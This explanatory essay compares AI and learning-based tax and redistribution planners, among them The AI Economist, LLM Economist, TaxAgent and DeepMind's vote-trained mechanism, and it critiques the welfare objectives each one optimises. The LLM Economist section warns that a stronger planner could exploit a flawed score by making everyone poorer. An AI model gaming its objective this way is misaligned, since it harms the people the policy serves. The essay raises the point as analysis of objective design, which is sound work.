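The programmers who built tax planners for simulated economies wrote a score themselves rather than trying to combine people's views, and the planner searched for the tax rates that raised that score most. The best-known example is Salesforce's *The AI Economist*, which appeared as a preprint in 2020 and as a journal article in 2022.

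### Four workers, ten tax years and seven brackets

The main economy in the 2022 article is a grid game in which four or ten workers gather wood and stone, trade them for coins, and build houses. A house takes one unit of each material and earns its builder 10 to 30 coins, depending on skill. Every action takes effort. A run lasts ten tax years, and each year the planner picks a marginal rate for each of seven income brackets, from 0 to 100 percent in steps of five percentage points.

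The workers choose their own jobs. The less skilled learn to gather and sell materials, and the most skilled learn to buy materials and build, so one worker's income depends on what another decides to do.

Zheng and colleagues trained planners on two scores, equality times productivity and an objective they call utilitarian. They compared the results with no taxes, with a stylised version of the 2018 American federal schedule, and with a "Saez tax" that recalculates its rates from Saez's formula as incomes change. On an open map, where workers can walk to all the materials, the planner beat the Saez tax by these margins:

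| Score | 4 workers | 10 workers |
|---|---|---|
| "Utilitarian" | 8% | 2% |
| Equality times productivity | 12% | 8.6% |

With four workers, the two scores led to similar tax schedules, with the highest marginal rates on incomes between 39 and 160 coins and low rates in the brackets on either side. With ten workers, the schedules differed, and rates were lower overall under equality times productivity.

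Part of the planner's advantage comes from trade. Raising the tax rate on incomes from 204 to 510 coins directly affects only the best builder, who then buys less wood and stone. Prices fall, and the two least skilled workers earn less, although their incomes are far below that bracket. Saez's formula assumes that one person's response to a tax does not change another's income. An ordinary regression on the simulated incomes gave an elasticity of 0.87, but the formula performed best when Zheng and colleagues set the elasticity to about 3. They used that value in the comparison, so the planner outperformed a tuned version of the formula.

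Zheng and colleagues set the Saez tax's welfare weights in inverse proportion to income under both scores and retuned only its elasticity. This put the Saez tax at a disadvantage in the comparison that produced the 12 percent gain, because the planner was trained to maximise equality times productivity and the Saez formula had a different objective.

The ranking of the existing tax schedules also depended on the score. The Saez tax always ranked above the American schedule on the "utilitarian" score, but the American schedule often ranked higher on equality times productivity, especially with ten workers. Both comparisons used the same workers, map and tax systems.

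### What equality times productivity counts

With two people, equality times productivity is twice the poorer person's income. With more people, it is still a weighted sum of incomes. For N people, the normalized Gini index is the sum of the income gaps between all pairs of people, divided by N − 1 and by total income. Multiplying total income by one minus this index gives

score = total income − (sum of all gaps) / (N − 1).

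Now line people up from poorest to richest and give one more coin to the k-th poorest. Her gap with each of the k − 1 people below her grows by one, and her gap with each of the N − k people above her shrinks by one. Total income rises by one. The score therefore changes by

1 − ((k − 1) − (N − k)) / (N − 1) = 2(N − k) / (N − 1).

With four people, the welfare weights from poorest to richest are 2, 4/3, 2/3 and 0. Suppose the four have 1, 2, 3 and 10 coins. The total is 16 and the gaps between each pair of people add up to 28, so the score is 16 − 28/3, or about 6.67. The weighted sum gives the same result: 2 × 1 + 4/3 × 2 + 2/3 × 3 + 0 × 10 ≈ 6.67.

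If the richest person gets an eleventh coin, productivity rises, equality falls, and the score stays at 6.67. Her extra coins don't change the score, however many people there are. Her work raises it only through the tax she pays and what she buys from the others.

The weights depend on people's rank, not on the gaps between them. A coin for the second-poorest person counts two thirds as much as one for the poorest, whether the gap between them is one coin or a thousand.

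Amartya Sen proposed a similar score in 1976 to adjust national income for inequality. It multiplies average income by one minus the ordinary Gini index. Sen's score also weights incomes by rank, but it gives the richest person a small positive weight, which shrinks towards zero as the population grows. The table compares the value of one more coin to each of the four people, scaled so that the values average 1. The last two rows use an inequality aversion (η) of 0.5, and the last row holds the inverse-income weights fixed.

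| Objective | Has 1 | Has 2 | Has 3 | Has 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equality times productivity | 2 | 1.33 | 0.67 | 0 |
| Sen's measure | 1.75 | 1.25 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Utilitarian, each person counted equally | 1.54 | 1.09 | 0.89 | 0.49 |
| Utility weighted by inverse income | 2.54 | 0.90 | 0.49 | 0.08 |

Economists have studied rank-based weights too. In 2022, Laurent Simula and Alain Trannoy solved the optimal income tax problem for a family of rank-based objectives, including ones based on the Gini index. A well-designed income tax leaves people in the same order, so each person's weight stays fixed while the planner varies the rates, which makes the problem easier to solve.

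In a large population, the average welfare weight of people above a given income (G in Saez's formula) equals the share of people who earn more than that income. At the median, G is 0.5, so the best marginal rate is 44 percent if *a* is 2.5 and the elasticity is 0.25. At the very top, G is 0 and the rate is the same as under maximin.

Those rates hold only if the objective takes account of effort, and equality times productivity doesn't. The usual sum leaves out the take-home pay that people lose when they choose to work less, but a score that counts only coins has to include it. If g is the weight of the people whose rate changes, the condition for the best rate becomes

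T' / (1 − T') = (1 − G) / (a × e) − g.

At the median, g is 1, and the best marginal rate falls from 44 percent to minus 25 percent. The government would pay the median worker to work extra hours even when she would rather not, because the score includes her earnings from those hours but not how tired they make her. For the same reason, Kanbur and colleagues found that a poverty index leads to wage subsidies for the very poorest. At the top of the income scale, g is close to 0, so the correction hardly matters.

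The simulated planner could not set a rate below zero, but the lower rates it chose with ten workers when maximising equality times productivity fit this analysis. They also fit the simpler explanation that the other score puts more weight on the poorest.

### A "utilitarian" score with unequal weights

Zheng and colleagues' "utilitarian" score does not count everyone equally. It multiplies each worker's utility by a weight in inverse proportion to her income, with the weights scaled to add up to one. (Their text describes the weights as based on income before tax, while the formula uses the coins a worker holds.)

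Weighting by inverse income makes the utility of the cleaner, who has 20,000 dollars to spend, count eight times as much as that of the surgeon, who has 160,000. With an η of 1, a dollar to the cleaner then counts 64 times as much as a dollar to the surgeon, the same ratio as for an ordinary utilitarian with an η of 2. As long as the weights stay fixed, weighting by inverse income has the same effect on the value of a dollar as adding 1 to η.

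The difference matters most in the one-step economy that Zheng and colleagues used to validate their method, where 100 workers each choose how many hours to work. Utility there is income after tax minus the disutility of effort, so η is 0 and a planner that counted the workers equally would not redistribute. All the redistribution therefore comes from the inverse-income weights. The trained planner and the Saez tax produced nearly the same schedule, which is good evidence that the learning method works. It is not evidence that the weights are right, because Zheng and colleagues supplied them to both.

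Recalculating the weights whenever incomes change, as the formula implies, can also conflict with the Pareto principle. Suppose utility is the logarithm of spending, and the surgeon's spending rises from 160,000 to 200,000 while the cleaner's stays the same. The surgeon is better off and nobody is worse off, but the score drops from 10.134 to 10.113 because the surgeon's utility, which is higher than the cleaner's, now gets less weight in the average.

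Someone who wants a dollar to count in inverse proportion to what a person already has can easily avoid this problem by adding up the logarithms of everyone's spending, with each person weighted equally.

### The LLM Economist

In *LLM Economist*, first released in July 2025, a language model plays each of up to 100 workers in the main experiments. Each worker has a wage drawn from American census data and a written persona, such as a teacher, an entrepreneur or a retail clerk, and chooses to work anywhere from 0 to 100 hours a week. Another copy of the model plays the planner, which sees a summary of past incomes and scores and may change each bracket's tax rate by up to 20 percentage points a year. The planner's score is the sum of each worker's utility divided by that worker's income before tax.

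Karten and colleagues don't rescale the weights to add up to one, so the score can fall when a worker does better even if there is nobody to compare her with. Take a single untaxed worker whose pay doubles from 100 to 200 for the same hours, and ignore the cost of her effort. Her contribution to the score changes as follows:

| η | Earning 100 | Earning 200 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.99 | 0.995 |
| 0.1 | 0.69 | 0.65 |
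| 0.5 | 0.18 | 0.13 |
| 1 | 0.046 | 0.026 |

She is better off in every row, but the score rises only when η is 0. When η is 0.5, the score starts to fall once income passes 4 units. Karten and colleagues don't state which η they used or how much utility an hour of work takes away, so readers can't calculate the size of the effect in their runs from the article.

Part of the problem doesn't depend on those numbers. A worker who has chosen her hours well loses almost no utility by working slightly less, but her pre-tax income falls noticeably. Because the score divides by that income, it rises as long as her utility is positive.

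The score can reward a planner for making everyone poorer even when there is no inequality to reduce. In an example with identical workers, utility is linear in money and earning z takes effort worth z²/200. Without a tax, everyone earns 100 and has a utility of 50, which adds 0.5 per worker to the score. A 20 percent tax, returned in equal shares, lowers earnings to 80 and utility to 48 but raises the score to 0.6 per worker. At 90 percent, earnings are 10, utility is 9.5, and the score is 0.95 per worker. Kaplow and Shavell's theorem predicts a conflict of this kind, since the score depends on income before tax as well as on utility.

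The planner may not have exploited the flaw in its score, since Karten and colleagues report that the distribution of income before tax stayed stable during training. But their planner was a small model, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters. It reached about 90 percent of the highest score they could find, while GPT-4o reached 98 percent. A stronger planner is more likely to exploit such a flaw.

In half of the experiments, the score also includes the workers' opinions. The model that plays a worker judges whether its persona would be satisfied with the taxes, and if not, the simulation subtracts a penalty from that worker's utility. Karten and colleagues set the penalty so that being one bracket away from what the persona wants halves the worker's utility. In one example, an entrepreneur is satisfied if he keeps at least 65 cents of his next dollar and pays less than 25 percent of his income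 overall. A teacher persona thinks the wealthy should pay more.

This makes a person's view of what is fair part of her welfare. A planner can then raise welfare by giving people a tax schedule they approve of, even if their money and hours stay the same. Dissatisfaction lowered one worker's utility by about 30,000 units in the first tax year, but this gap had almost closed by the last. Some would say that a government should respond to such views, but a language model wrote the personas in this simulation, so their text helps determine which taxes score highest. Because the score divides by income, the same penalty counts ten times as much for a worker who earns a tenth as much.

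With these opinionated workers and seven brackets, the planner's schedule scored 93 percent higher than American rates, and a schedule found by trying small changes to the rates scored 114 percent higher. With purely rational workers and three brackets, a Saez schedule also scored higher than the planner's. According to the article's abstract, however, the planner improves on Saez solutions. The comparison is a little unfair to the planner because both better schedules started from the one it had found.

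In a voting variant, the workers elect a planner every year after reading the candidates' platforms. With three workers, two kept electing each other and held the third's utility about 25 percent below their own. With 100 workers, the planner changed almost every year, and the score jumped when a good tax schedule won but drifted after a poor one.

### A planner told to do what it considers best

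In *TaxAgent* (Wang, Fang and colleagues, 2025), a language model sets the tax rates for 50 simulated households over 120 months, with no formula to maximise. Its prompt lists everyone's income and wealth, the past tax rates, and recent figures for productivity and equality. The model is then asked to build the society "that you consider best for society", with total freedom over the rates.

Wang and colleagues present this as an advance on contested welfare calculations. But the model still applies whatever weights it happened to acquire in training, and an outsider could only infer them from the rates it picks. In the sample prompt, the model had already raised six of the seven American rates, including the top one from 37 to 45 percent, and no one had to give a reason. The prompt also influences the model's choices by reporting equality and productivity but not poverty or hours of work.

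Wang and colleagues judged the outcome by equality times productivity, which they had not given the model as a goal. On that measure, TaxAgent matched the Saez and American schedules for the first 40 months and did better than them afterwards. Two other language models did about as well in the planner's role, except that GPT-4o dropped slightly after month 100.

The formula in the appendix differs slightly from the one in *The AI Economist*. It uses the ordinary Gini index and multiplies by a constant, so it is Sen's measure in a different unit. It also uses wealth instead of income, so a household that spends its pay on food adds less to the score than one that saves it. The formula shows no correction for prices, although inflation under TaxAgent was about 8 percent a year. Rising prices cannot explain the whole ranking, because the economy without taxes had the highest inflation and the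 worst score.

The Saez benchmark is weaker here than in Zheng and colleagues' experiments. Wang and colleagues print a general formula for it that contains no welfare weights and replaces Saez's term for redistribution with the share of people with higher incomes. That share falls as income rises, which may be why the benchmark taxed the poor at higher rates than the rich.

In the tax game mentioned earlier, the government's reward is output divided by the Gini index. If the index falls from 0.10 to 0.05, that reward doubles, so the planner would give up to half of the country's output to achieve it. Equality times productivity also combines output with the Gini index, but under that score the same fall in inequality is worth only about 5 percent of output.

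Rawat describes TaxAI, a 2024 simulator with up to ten thousand households, and a 2025 planner trained in it. Output per person under the newer planner was four times that under a Saez schedule and nineteen times that under the 2022 American schedule. No real tax reform has had an effect nearly that large, so the figures probably reflect how the simulator treats the American schedule. They also don't measure how the output was distributed.

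### What a simulated gain measures

A gain of 8 percent on a utilitarian score is hard to interpret because utility has no natural zero. If welfare rises from 50 to 54, the gain is 8 percent. Adding 50 to everyone's utility would not change any worker's choices, but welfare would then rise from 100 to 104, a gain of 4 percent. For the score in *LLM Economist*, adding a constant could even change which tax schedule scores highest, since the constant is also divided by income. Equality times productivity is measured in coins, so its percentages have a fixed meaning, but 12 percent on one score can't be compared with 8 percent on another.

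Experiments can test whether a given score leads to certain taxes, and whether those taxes lead to certain incomes. In the 2020 preprint, Zheng and colleagues had people play a version of the building game for real money on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. The game used tax rates that the planner had learned from simulated workers, without retraining. In simulation, the planner had beaten the Saez tax by 16 percent on equality times productivity. With human players, the two were about equal on that score, although the planner's rates did better on welfare weighted by inverse income. The simulation therefore only partly predicted how people would respond. Zheng and colleagues treat the result as preliminary and do not endorse the tax schedules.

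Simulations with more workers, real data and more realistic behaviour could show more accurately how much output a society loses when it switches from one score to another, and who ends up with less. That would help someone choose an objective, because people may drop a principle after seeing its consequences. But when the American tax schedule beats the Saez tax on one score and loses on the other, both results can be correct, and a better simulation would not settle which score a government should care about.

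## Showing the trade-off between equality and output instead of fixing one objective

Some researchers would leave the choice of objective open. The designer predicts how each tax schedule would affect equality and output, and discards every schedule that another beats on both. People then choose among the rest. Economists call the remaining schedules a Pareto frontier, because switching from one to another can improve one goal only by giving up some of the other.

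### Four policies

Suppose the search ends with four schedules. Equality and output here are the two parts of equality times productivity.

| Policy | Equality | Output | Equality times productivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.30 | 100 | 30 |
| B | 0.60 | 80 | 48 |
| C | 0.80 | 60 | 48 |
| D | 0.95 | 35 | 33.25 |

A schedule with an equality of 0.55 and an output of 70 would not make the list, because B is better on both. A planner trained on equality times productivity has no reason to prefer B to C and would return whichever it happened to reach, even though the country produces a quarter less under C. Someone who sees the table can ask whether the extra equality is worth that much output, a question they wouldn't know to ask if they saw only the planner's answer.

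Zheng and colleagues similarly describe good tax policies as points on a frontier that runs from an untaxed free market to an equal division of all income. But neither their planners nor the others in the previous section produced such a frontier.

### Finding the points

The simplest method is to train the planner repeatedly on a weighted sum of the goals, changing the weights each time. A scores highest if the designer would give up less than 0.67 units of output for 0.01 of equality, B if the figure is between 0.67 and 1, C if it is between 1 and 1.67, and D if it is higher. Trying enough weights would find all four.

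Weighted sums can also miss points on the frontier. Suppose three policies score (0, 1), (0.4, 0.5) and (1, 0) on two goals. None of them beats another on both, so all three are on the frontier. With a weight of w on the first goal and 1 − w on the second, the middle policy scores 0.5 − 0.1w, while the extremes score 1 − w and w. The better extreme always scores higher than the middle policy. At equal weights, both extremes score 0.5 and the middle scores 0.45. A designer who used only weighted sums would therefore offer people the two extremes and leave out the compromise. A coin toss between the extremes would do better than the compromise on average, but the country would still end up with one of the extremes.

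Another method is to set a minimum for one goal and maximise the other. If the first goal must reach at least 0.3, this selects the middle policy, which scores higher on the second goal than (1, 0). Varying the minimum finds every point on a two-goal frontier.

However, the search will sacrifice whatever the minimums leave out. *Tax reform as a constrained optimization problem* (2025) presents software that guarantees certain taxpayers an income and then minimises the revenue lost. In one example, with rates from 10 to 50 percent, the solver raised the top rates to 64 percent and collected 7.4 percent more revenue, because nothing protected the people who paid them. The software treats each tax bill as a linear function of the rates, which is accurate only if people's incomes don't respond to the rates.

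Learning systems can also receive a separate reward for each goal and keep every policy that can't be improved on one goal without doing worse on another. Researchers have used reinforcement learning to explore such frontiers for COVID-19 policies. *Scalable Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning with Fairness Guarantees using Lorenz Dominance* (2024) uses a stricter test for which policies to keep. One outcome Lorenz-dominates another if the worst-off person has at least as much, the two worst-off together have at least as much, and so on up to the whole population, with more in at least one of these totals. Incomes of 30 and 50 therefore dominate incomes of 20 and 60, even though one person has less. This test leaves fewer policies to choose from, but it builds in a judgment in favour of equality.

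### Tax systems that no weights could justify

A frontier can also treat each person's well-being as a separate goal. A tax system is then Pareto efficient if no other system would make someone better off without making anyone worse off. Checking this requires information about behaviour and incomes but no welfare weights.

Werning's *Pareto Efficient Income Taxation* (2007) uses Mirrlees's model to derive a test of whether a tax schedule is Pareto efficient. Suppose the state lowers the tax bill only for people earning exactly 50,000 dollars. Some people who earned slightly less will work more to reach that income, and some who earned slightly more will work less. If the number of people falls steeply with income at that point, the first group is much larger, and the extra tax it pays can exceed what the state loses on everyone else. Taxes should therefore be low where the number of people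 falls steeply with income.

For top incomes, the test gives an upper limit on the marginal rate. If people don't work more to make up for lost income, the limit equals the rate that a maximin designer would choose. Any rate from zero up to the limit can be efficient, including the rates favored by most people who disagree about the top rate. Werning finds large sets of both efficient and inefficient tax schedules.

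He also applied the test to American tax returns from 1979 to 1990, simplifying the tax code to a flat 30 percent rate. That schedule failed at middle and high incomes when he assumed an elasticity of 1 and no extra work in response to lost income. It passed with an elasticity of 0.5 and logarithmic utility. The test requires no judgment about fairness, but its result depends on an elasticity that economists dispute.

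Efficiency is also easier to reconcile with some common moral views than utilitarianism is. A utilitarian would tax tall people more. Under Werning's test, a single schedule for tall and short people can be efficient if the two groups don't differ too much. *On the Efficiency of Equal Sacrifice Income Tax Schedules* applies the test to schedules under which everyone gives up the same amount of utility, and finds inefficiency only at very high incomes.

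Bierbrauer, Boyer and Hansen (2023), in *Pareto-Improving Tax Reforms and the Earned Income Tax Credit*, turn the test into a calculation about revenue. Take the earlier reform that raised the rate by one point between 60,000 and 61,000 dollars. It brought in a net 3,000 dollars, and each person above the band paid 10 dollars more. If the country has 1,000 inhabitants, the revenue is 3 dollars per inhabitant. Dividing that by the 10 dollars gives R, which is 0.3 at this income. An existing system is inefficient if R does any of the following:

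- It falls below 0 at some income. Cutting the rate there would raise revenue.
- It rises above 1. Raising the rate would then bring in more than 10 dollars per inhabitant, so even the people who pay the extra 10 would gain once the state shared the money out.
- It increases with income anywhere. Suppose R is 0.2 at 10,000 dollars and 0.3 at 20,000. Cutting the rate by a point in a band at 10,000 costs 2,000 dollars, and raising it by a point at 20,000 brings in 3,000. People between the two bands pay 10 dollars less, nobody pays more, and the state has 1,000 dollars left over.

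If R passes all three checks, no small reform of any shape can make everyone better off. Bierbrauer and colleagues prove that this happens exactly when the welfare weights that would justify the system are never negative. Jacquet and Lehmann (*Generalized Production Efficiency*, 2025) report that the test stays the same if taxes also change wages and other factor prices. This matters because the workers in Zheng and colleagues' simulation affected each other's incomes.

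Bierbrauer and colleagues applied the test to the American tax and benefit system of 1974, when many single parents on welfare faced marginal rates above 70 percent. In the working-paper version, Bierbrauer, Boyer and Hansen (2021) used California's benefit rules for parents with two children and found that R was below zero between about 1,500 and 5,400 dollars of annual earnings. A tax cut in that range would therefore have paid for itself. For single people without children, the inefficiency was negligible.

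In 1975 Congress introduced the Earned Income Tax Credit, which cut the marginal tax rate by 10 points on earnings up to 4,000 dollars and raised it by 10 points between 4,000 and 8,000. The old system was inefficient, but under plausible assumptions this reform was not a Pareto improvement, because it raised rates on some earnings where they were already too high. A credit covering earnings up to about 10,250 dollars would have made everyone better off. For each point of change in the rates, it would have left 12.60 dollars per single parent to share out, compared with one cent per childless person. An expansion in 1979 went in a Pareto-improving direction.

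These results strongly support running the test before anyone argues about weights. But the test doesn't show which of the improvements it finds to choose. Bierbrauer and colleagues rank them by the revenue left after compensating everyone who would lose, and they acknowledge that identifying the best one generally requires an objective.

### Trying many sets of weights

A designer can also check whether a recommendation holds under many different weights. *Testing Centralized and Polycentric Computational Planning* (Fernández Salguero, 2026) does this for a question other than taxes. It compares a central planner with two kinds of market in simulated economies and adds up eleven kinds of loss, including unmet need, inequality, corruption, rights violations and pollution. It draws 25 sets of weights at random, then raises the weights on unmet essential needs and rights. The planner had a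 lower loss than the stronger of the two markets under every set, in all fifteen economies.

This is weak evidence for planning, as Fernández Salguero says. The program fixed the planner's rights violations at zero, and under the market, 61 of the 150 sectors in a typical economy had no firm. Changing the weights can't correct for losses that the simulation measures unfairly.

Fernández Salguero also criticises the scales on which losses are measured. Nothing makes one unit of corruption comparable to one unit of pollution, and a loss that varies widely will outweigh one that varies little, even if their weights are equal. Scale also affects the choice among the four tax policies. Suppose the weight on equality is drawn at random between 0 and 1, and output gets the rest. If the designer divides output by 100, D scores highest for 37.5 percent of the weights. If the designer divides it by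 200, D scores highest for 54.5 percent, although the policies are the same.

It is better to report the trade-off at which the top-ranked option changes. B overtakes A when 0.01 of equality is worth 0.67 units of output, whatever scale the computer uses. Fernández Salguero recommends calculating these thresholds for all eleven losses, which is feasible because the total is a weighted sum.

Someone who still needs one answer can choose the policy with the smallest worst-case regret. The regret of a policy under given weights is how far it falls short of the best policy under those weights. With output divided by 100, the regrets are largest when only one goal counts:

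| Policy | Regret if only output counts | Regret if only equality counts | Worst regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| B | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| C | 0.40 | 0.15 | 0.40 |
| D | 0.65 | 0 | 0.65 |

B has the smallest worst regret. But if the designer first rules out weights on equality below 0.2 as unreasonable, C's worst regret drops to 0.22, which is then the smallest. With this rule, the designer doesn't have to choose one set of weights, but someone must still decide which sets to consider, and the extreme ones have the most influence.

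Fixed limits are for things that people don't want to trade at all, because in a weighted sum a large enough gain in output makes up for any violation of rights. Fernández Salguero proposes discarding every outcome that crosses a limit and comparing only the rest, though the study runs neither this nor the regret rule. A small change in a limit can cause a large change in output. If the law requires an equality of at least 0.60 and the government otherwise maximises output, the government picks B. At 0.61 it must pick C and lose 20 units of output, so whoever sets the limit should look at the frontier first.

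### The axes and the person who picks

Choosing which goals to plot is already a value judgment. If the country had only two people, the four policies would give them these incomes:

| Policy | Poorer person | Richer person |
|---|---|---|
| A | 15 | 85 |
| B | 24 | 56 |
| C | 24 | 36 |
| D | 16.6 | 18.4 |

C is on the frontier of equality and output, but the poorer person gets no more income under C than under B, and the richer person gets 20 less. If the axes were the two people's incomes, only A and B would remain on the frontier. Someone who values equality for its own sake would object to dropping C, and so might a richer person who prefers the free time she has under C. *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (2026) similarly plots the after-tax wages of workers whose pay AI raises against those of workers whose pay it lowers. Requiring that neither group end up worse off than before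 AI still leaves a range of points on the frontier to choose from.

Defenders can reply that a single score makes the same judgment and hides it, and that a designer can draw several frontiers. But adding goals lengthens the list of undominated policies. If 1,000 policies got random, unrelated scores, about 7 would be undominated on two goals and about 850 on eleven. Scores on real goals often move together, so the list would usually be shorter, but a minister could not sensibly compare even fifty tax schedules on eleven goals, so somebody has to pick a few to show her. If she prefers moderate options and sees only A, C and D, she will probably choose C without knowing about B.

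The last objection is that whoever picks the point still sets the weights. This is true. A minister who chooses C over the other three has decided that 0.01 of equality is worth between 1 and 1.67 units of output. *Welfare as a Guiding Principle for Machine Learning* (2025) likewise separates the question of how to reach an efficient state from that of which efficient state is preferable, and uses a social planner's weights to settle the second. But the minister can see what she would give up before she chooses, and others can see it afterwards. With a single score, the programmer makes that choice when writing the formula, often without knowing which schedules it will favour.

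## A redistribution rule trained to win votes in an online experiment

People could vote on the rules they live under, instead of leaving the choice to a minister or a programmer. In *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI* (2022), Koster, Balaguer and colleagues at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, tested this idea by training a planner to share out money in an online game in whatever way would win the most votes from the players.

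### Four players and a common fund

In each of ten rounds, one "head" player always receives 10 coins, and three "tail" players each receive the same amount, between 2 and 10 depending on the group. Koster and colleagues assigned these roles at random. Each player privately decides how many coins to put into a common fund and keeps the rest. The fund is multiplied by 1.6, and a rule then divides it among the four players. At the end, the players exchange their coins for money.

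They started with three rules:

- **Strict egalitarian:** everyone gets a quarter of the fund.
- **Libertarian:** each player gets back 1.6 times what she put in.
- **Liberal egalitarian:** each player's share depends on the fraction of her coins that she put in, so she answers for her choice but not for her starting position.

If the head player puts in 5 of her 10 coins and each tail player puts in both of her 2 coins, the fund grows from 11 coins to 17.6.

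| Rule | Head player gets back | Each tail player gets back |
|---|---|---|
| Strict egalitarian | 4.4 | 4.4 |
| Libertarian | 8 | 3.2 |
| Liberal egalitarian | 2.5 | 5.0 |

Under the strict egalitarian rule, a player who puts a coin into the fund gets only 0.4 coins back, so each player gains by holding back while the others give. In an experiment with 756 people, contributions fell from round to round under this rule. Under the libertarian rule they rose, but the head player earned far more than the others.

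Under the liberal egalitarian rule, tail players quickly learned to contribute, but head players gave less when the others were poorer. If everyone contributes everything and the tail players have 2 coins each, the head player gets back only 6.4 of her 10 coins. If everyone has 10 coins, she gets back 16. So when inequality was high, the fund was missing much of the money the rule was supposed to share out.

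### From recorded games to a trained rule

Training a planner on live players would have been slow and expensive, so Koster and colleagues built virtual ones. They trained neural networks on about 4,000 records from pilot games to predict how many coins a person would contribute next, given what everyone had contributed and received so far.

The virtual players also had to vote. In the pilots, the best predictor of a person's vote was how much she got back from the fund divided by her endowment, the number of coins she received each round. The vote model adds up this ratio over the ten rounds under each of two rules. The larger the difference between the two totals, the more likely the player is to vote for the rule that paid her more.

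The planner was another neural network. Each round, it took everyone's endowments and contributions as input and computed how to divide the fund. Koster and colleagues trained it against the liberal egalitarian rule, which had won a tournament among many mixtures of the three starting rules. Training adjusted the planner to increase its expected number of votes from the virtual players. It had no memory of earlier rounds, partly so that people could describe the resulting rule in words.

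Koster and colleagues then tested the rule on new people, who played ten rounds under it and ten under a rival before voting. If a rule got three of the four votes, it had a 75 percent chance of being used in four bonus rounds. As when one randomly drawn voter decides, nobody has a reason to vote against their real preference. The researchers added the new games to their data and repeated the process.

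### How people voted

| Rival | Votes for the learned rule | Total votes |
|---|---|---|
| Strict egalitarian | 66.2% | 776 |
| Libertarian | 60.8% | 740 |
| Liberal egalitarian | 54.5% | 1,744 |
| Rule trained on "rational" players | 57.2% | 736 |
| Trained human referees | 62.4% | 244 |

The learned rule's narrow win over the liberal egalitarian rule came from groups with more equal endowments. When everyone had 10 coins, it got 64.5 percent of the votes. Under the most unequal endowments it got 47.4 percent, which is not reliably different from a tie.

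The learned rule mostly follows the liberal egalitarian one, paying players according to the fraction of their coins they contribute. The main difference is that it returns almost nothing to players who contribute less than about half. Koster and colleagues conclude that people in such games like rules that punish free riding.

The researchers also trained a second planner on virtual players who maximised their own winnings, to test whether the planner needed data on human behaviour. With unequal endowments, this second planner paid out mainly to the three tail players, who were a majority. Real head players soon stopped contributing, and the groups earned less in total. With equal endowments, people had no clear preference between the two planners.

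The human referees were 61 former players who trained for about an hour and earned £2 for each vote they won. They were reluctant to give the head player payouts as low as the learned rule's, and they rewarded tail players too little for contributing a large share of what they had.

The learned rule was more popular than the rules it was tested against, except where endowments were very unequal. Some other way of dividing the fund might still beat it, since majority preferences can form cycles.

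### The weights inside a vote

Koster and colleagues present vote-winning as a way to relieve researchers of the burden of choosing an objective. But the vote model contains welfare weights. Let D be a player's payouts divided by her endowment, added up over ten rounds under the learned rule, minus the same sum under its rival. The model puts her chance of voting for the learned rule at

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−1.4 × D)).

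One more coin raises a player's chance p of voting for the rule by about 1.4 × p × (1 − p) / endowment. For an undecided player (p = 0.5), that is 17.5 percentage points if her endowment is 2 and 3.5 points if it is 10. The planner maximises the sum of these chances, so a coin to the poorer player counts five times as much as one to the richer player. A utilitarian with an inequality aversion (η) of 1 would use the same ratio if the players had only their endowments to spend.

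The weights also depend on how close a player is to changing her vote. The table sets the weight of an undecided player with 10 coins at 1.

| Endowment | Undecided (D = 0) | Almost decided (D = 2 or −2) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 coins | 5 | 1.1 |
| 10 coins | 1 | 0.2 |

A player with an endowment of 2 reaches a D of 2 when she has received only four more coins over the ten rounds than she would have under the rival rule. After that, an extra coin for her is worth about as much to the planner as an extra coin for an undecided player who is five times as rich.

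The same happens to people who lose. Under a utilitarian objective with η above zero, a person's weight rises as she gets poorer, but here it falls once her vote is lost. Suppose the planner has to take four coins in total from two undecided tail players with endowments of 2. It can expect 0.40 votes from the pair if it takes two coins from each, and 0.56 if it takes all four from one of them, so the objective favours concentrating losses on a few people.

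The vote model also leaves out the coins that players keep. If the tail players have 2 coins each and contribute everything, a head player under the liberal egalitarian rule ends a round with 10 coins if she contributes nothing and 6.4 if she contributes everything. It scores the second outcome as better for her because more coins came back from the fund.

Koster and colleagues can reply that they have evidence for these weights, since relative payouts predicted votes in the pilots. They also report that the planner learned similar rules when they replaced the 1.4 with a wide range of other values. This is an advantage over a formula that a programmer picks without evidence. But the evidence is about what changes people's votes, and someone who thinks a coin should count for more when it goes to a person who has lost badly has no reason to accept that evidence as a measure of fairness.

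*HCMD-zero* (Balaguer, Köster and colleagues, 2022) removed the fixed formula. People played two games under the same rule and voted for the game they preferred, so the votes reflected differences in how the groups happened to play. A model learned to predict these votes, the planner trained against copies of itself to win them, and new people played under the improved rule. After seven rounds, the planner had learned a similar rule, with the same kind of threshold, from about a quarter as many games. It won 54.3 percent of votes against the liberal egalitarian rule, just short of the usual standard of statistical significance.

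The new vote model was linear in endowments, contributions and payouts, so it could not divide a payout by an endowment. If the payouts went in as plain coins, a coin had the same effect on an undecided player's own vote whether her endowment was 2 or 10. The planner still learned a similar rule, which suggests that the fivefold weight mattered less than the need to keep everyone contributing.

### Counting coins instead of votes

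In a later game, described in *Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour* (Koster, Pîslar and colleagues, 2025), the planner maximised the total number of coins that players took home, so every coin had the same weight. The planner had a pool of 200 coins to hand out to four players. Players returned as many coins as they liked, and the returned coins grew by 40 percent. The game lasted up to 40 rounds, or until the pool ran out.

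When the planner shared the pool equally, players returned too little and the pool usually collapsed. When it paid people in proportion to what they had last returned, anyone who returned nothing got nothing from then on. Players earned about 150 percent more under the learned rule than under the proportional one, and the Gini index of their earnings was just over 0.2 instead of just under 0.4. The learned rule cut off players who returned little, usually for one to five rounds, and then made them a generous offer.

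The objective put no weight on equality, but a player without coins cannot return any, so the planner had a reason to give coins to players who had none. Whether equal weights lead to equal incomes in a real economy depends on whether a lack of money limits poor people's output in the same way.

The 2025 team then wrote a simpler rule that imitates the learned one. It mixes the proportional and equal rules, giving the equal rule a weight of (pool / 200)^22, so it stays almost proportional until the pool is nearly full. At 97 percent full, the mix is about half and half. A retrained planner earned more than the simple rule but was less equal. Players also rated the simple rule fairer and easier to understand, and said they would rather play under it again.

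The players' preference for the simple rule is hard to interpret because those who played under it had read an explanation of how it worked, while those under the learned rule had read only that it aimed to make everyone as much money as possible. Still, the learned rule would rank higher on total earnings and the simple rule on players' ratings, so someone had to decide which measure counts.

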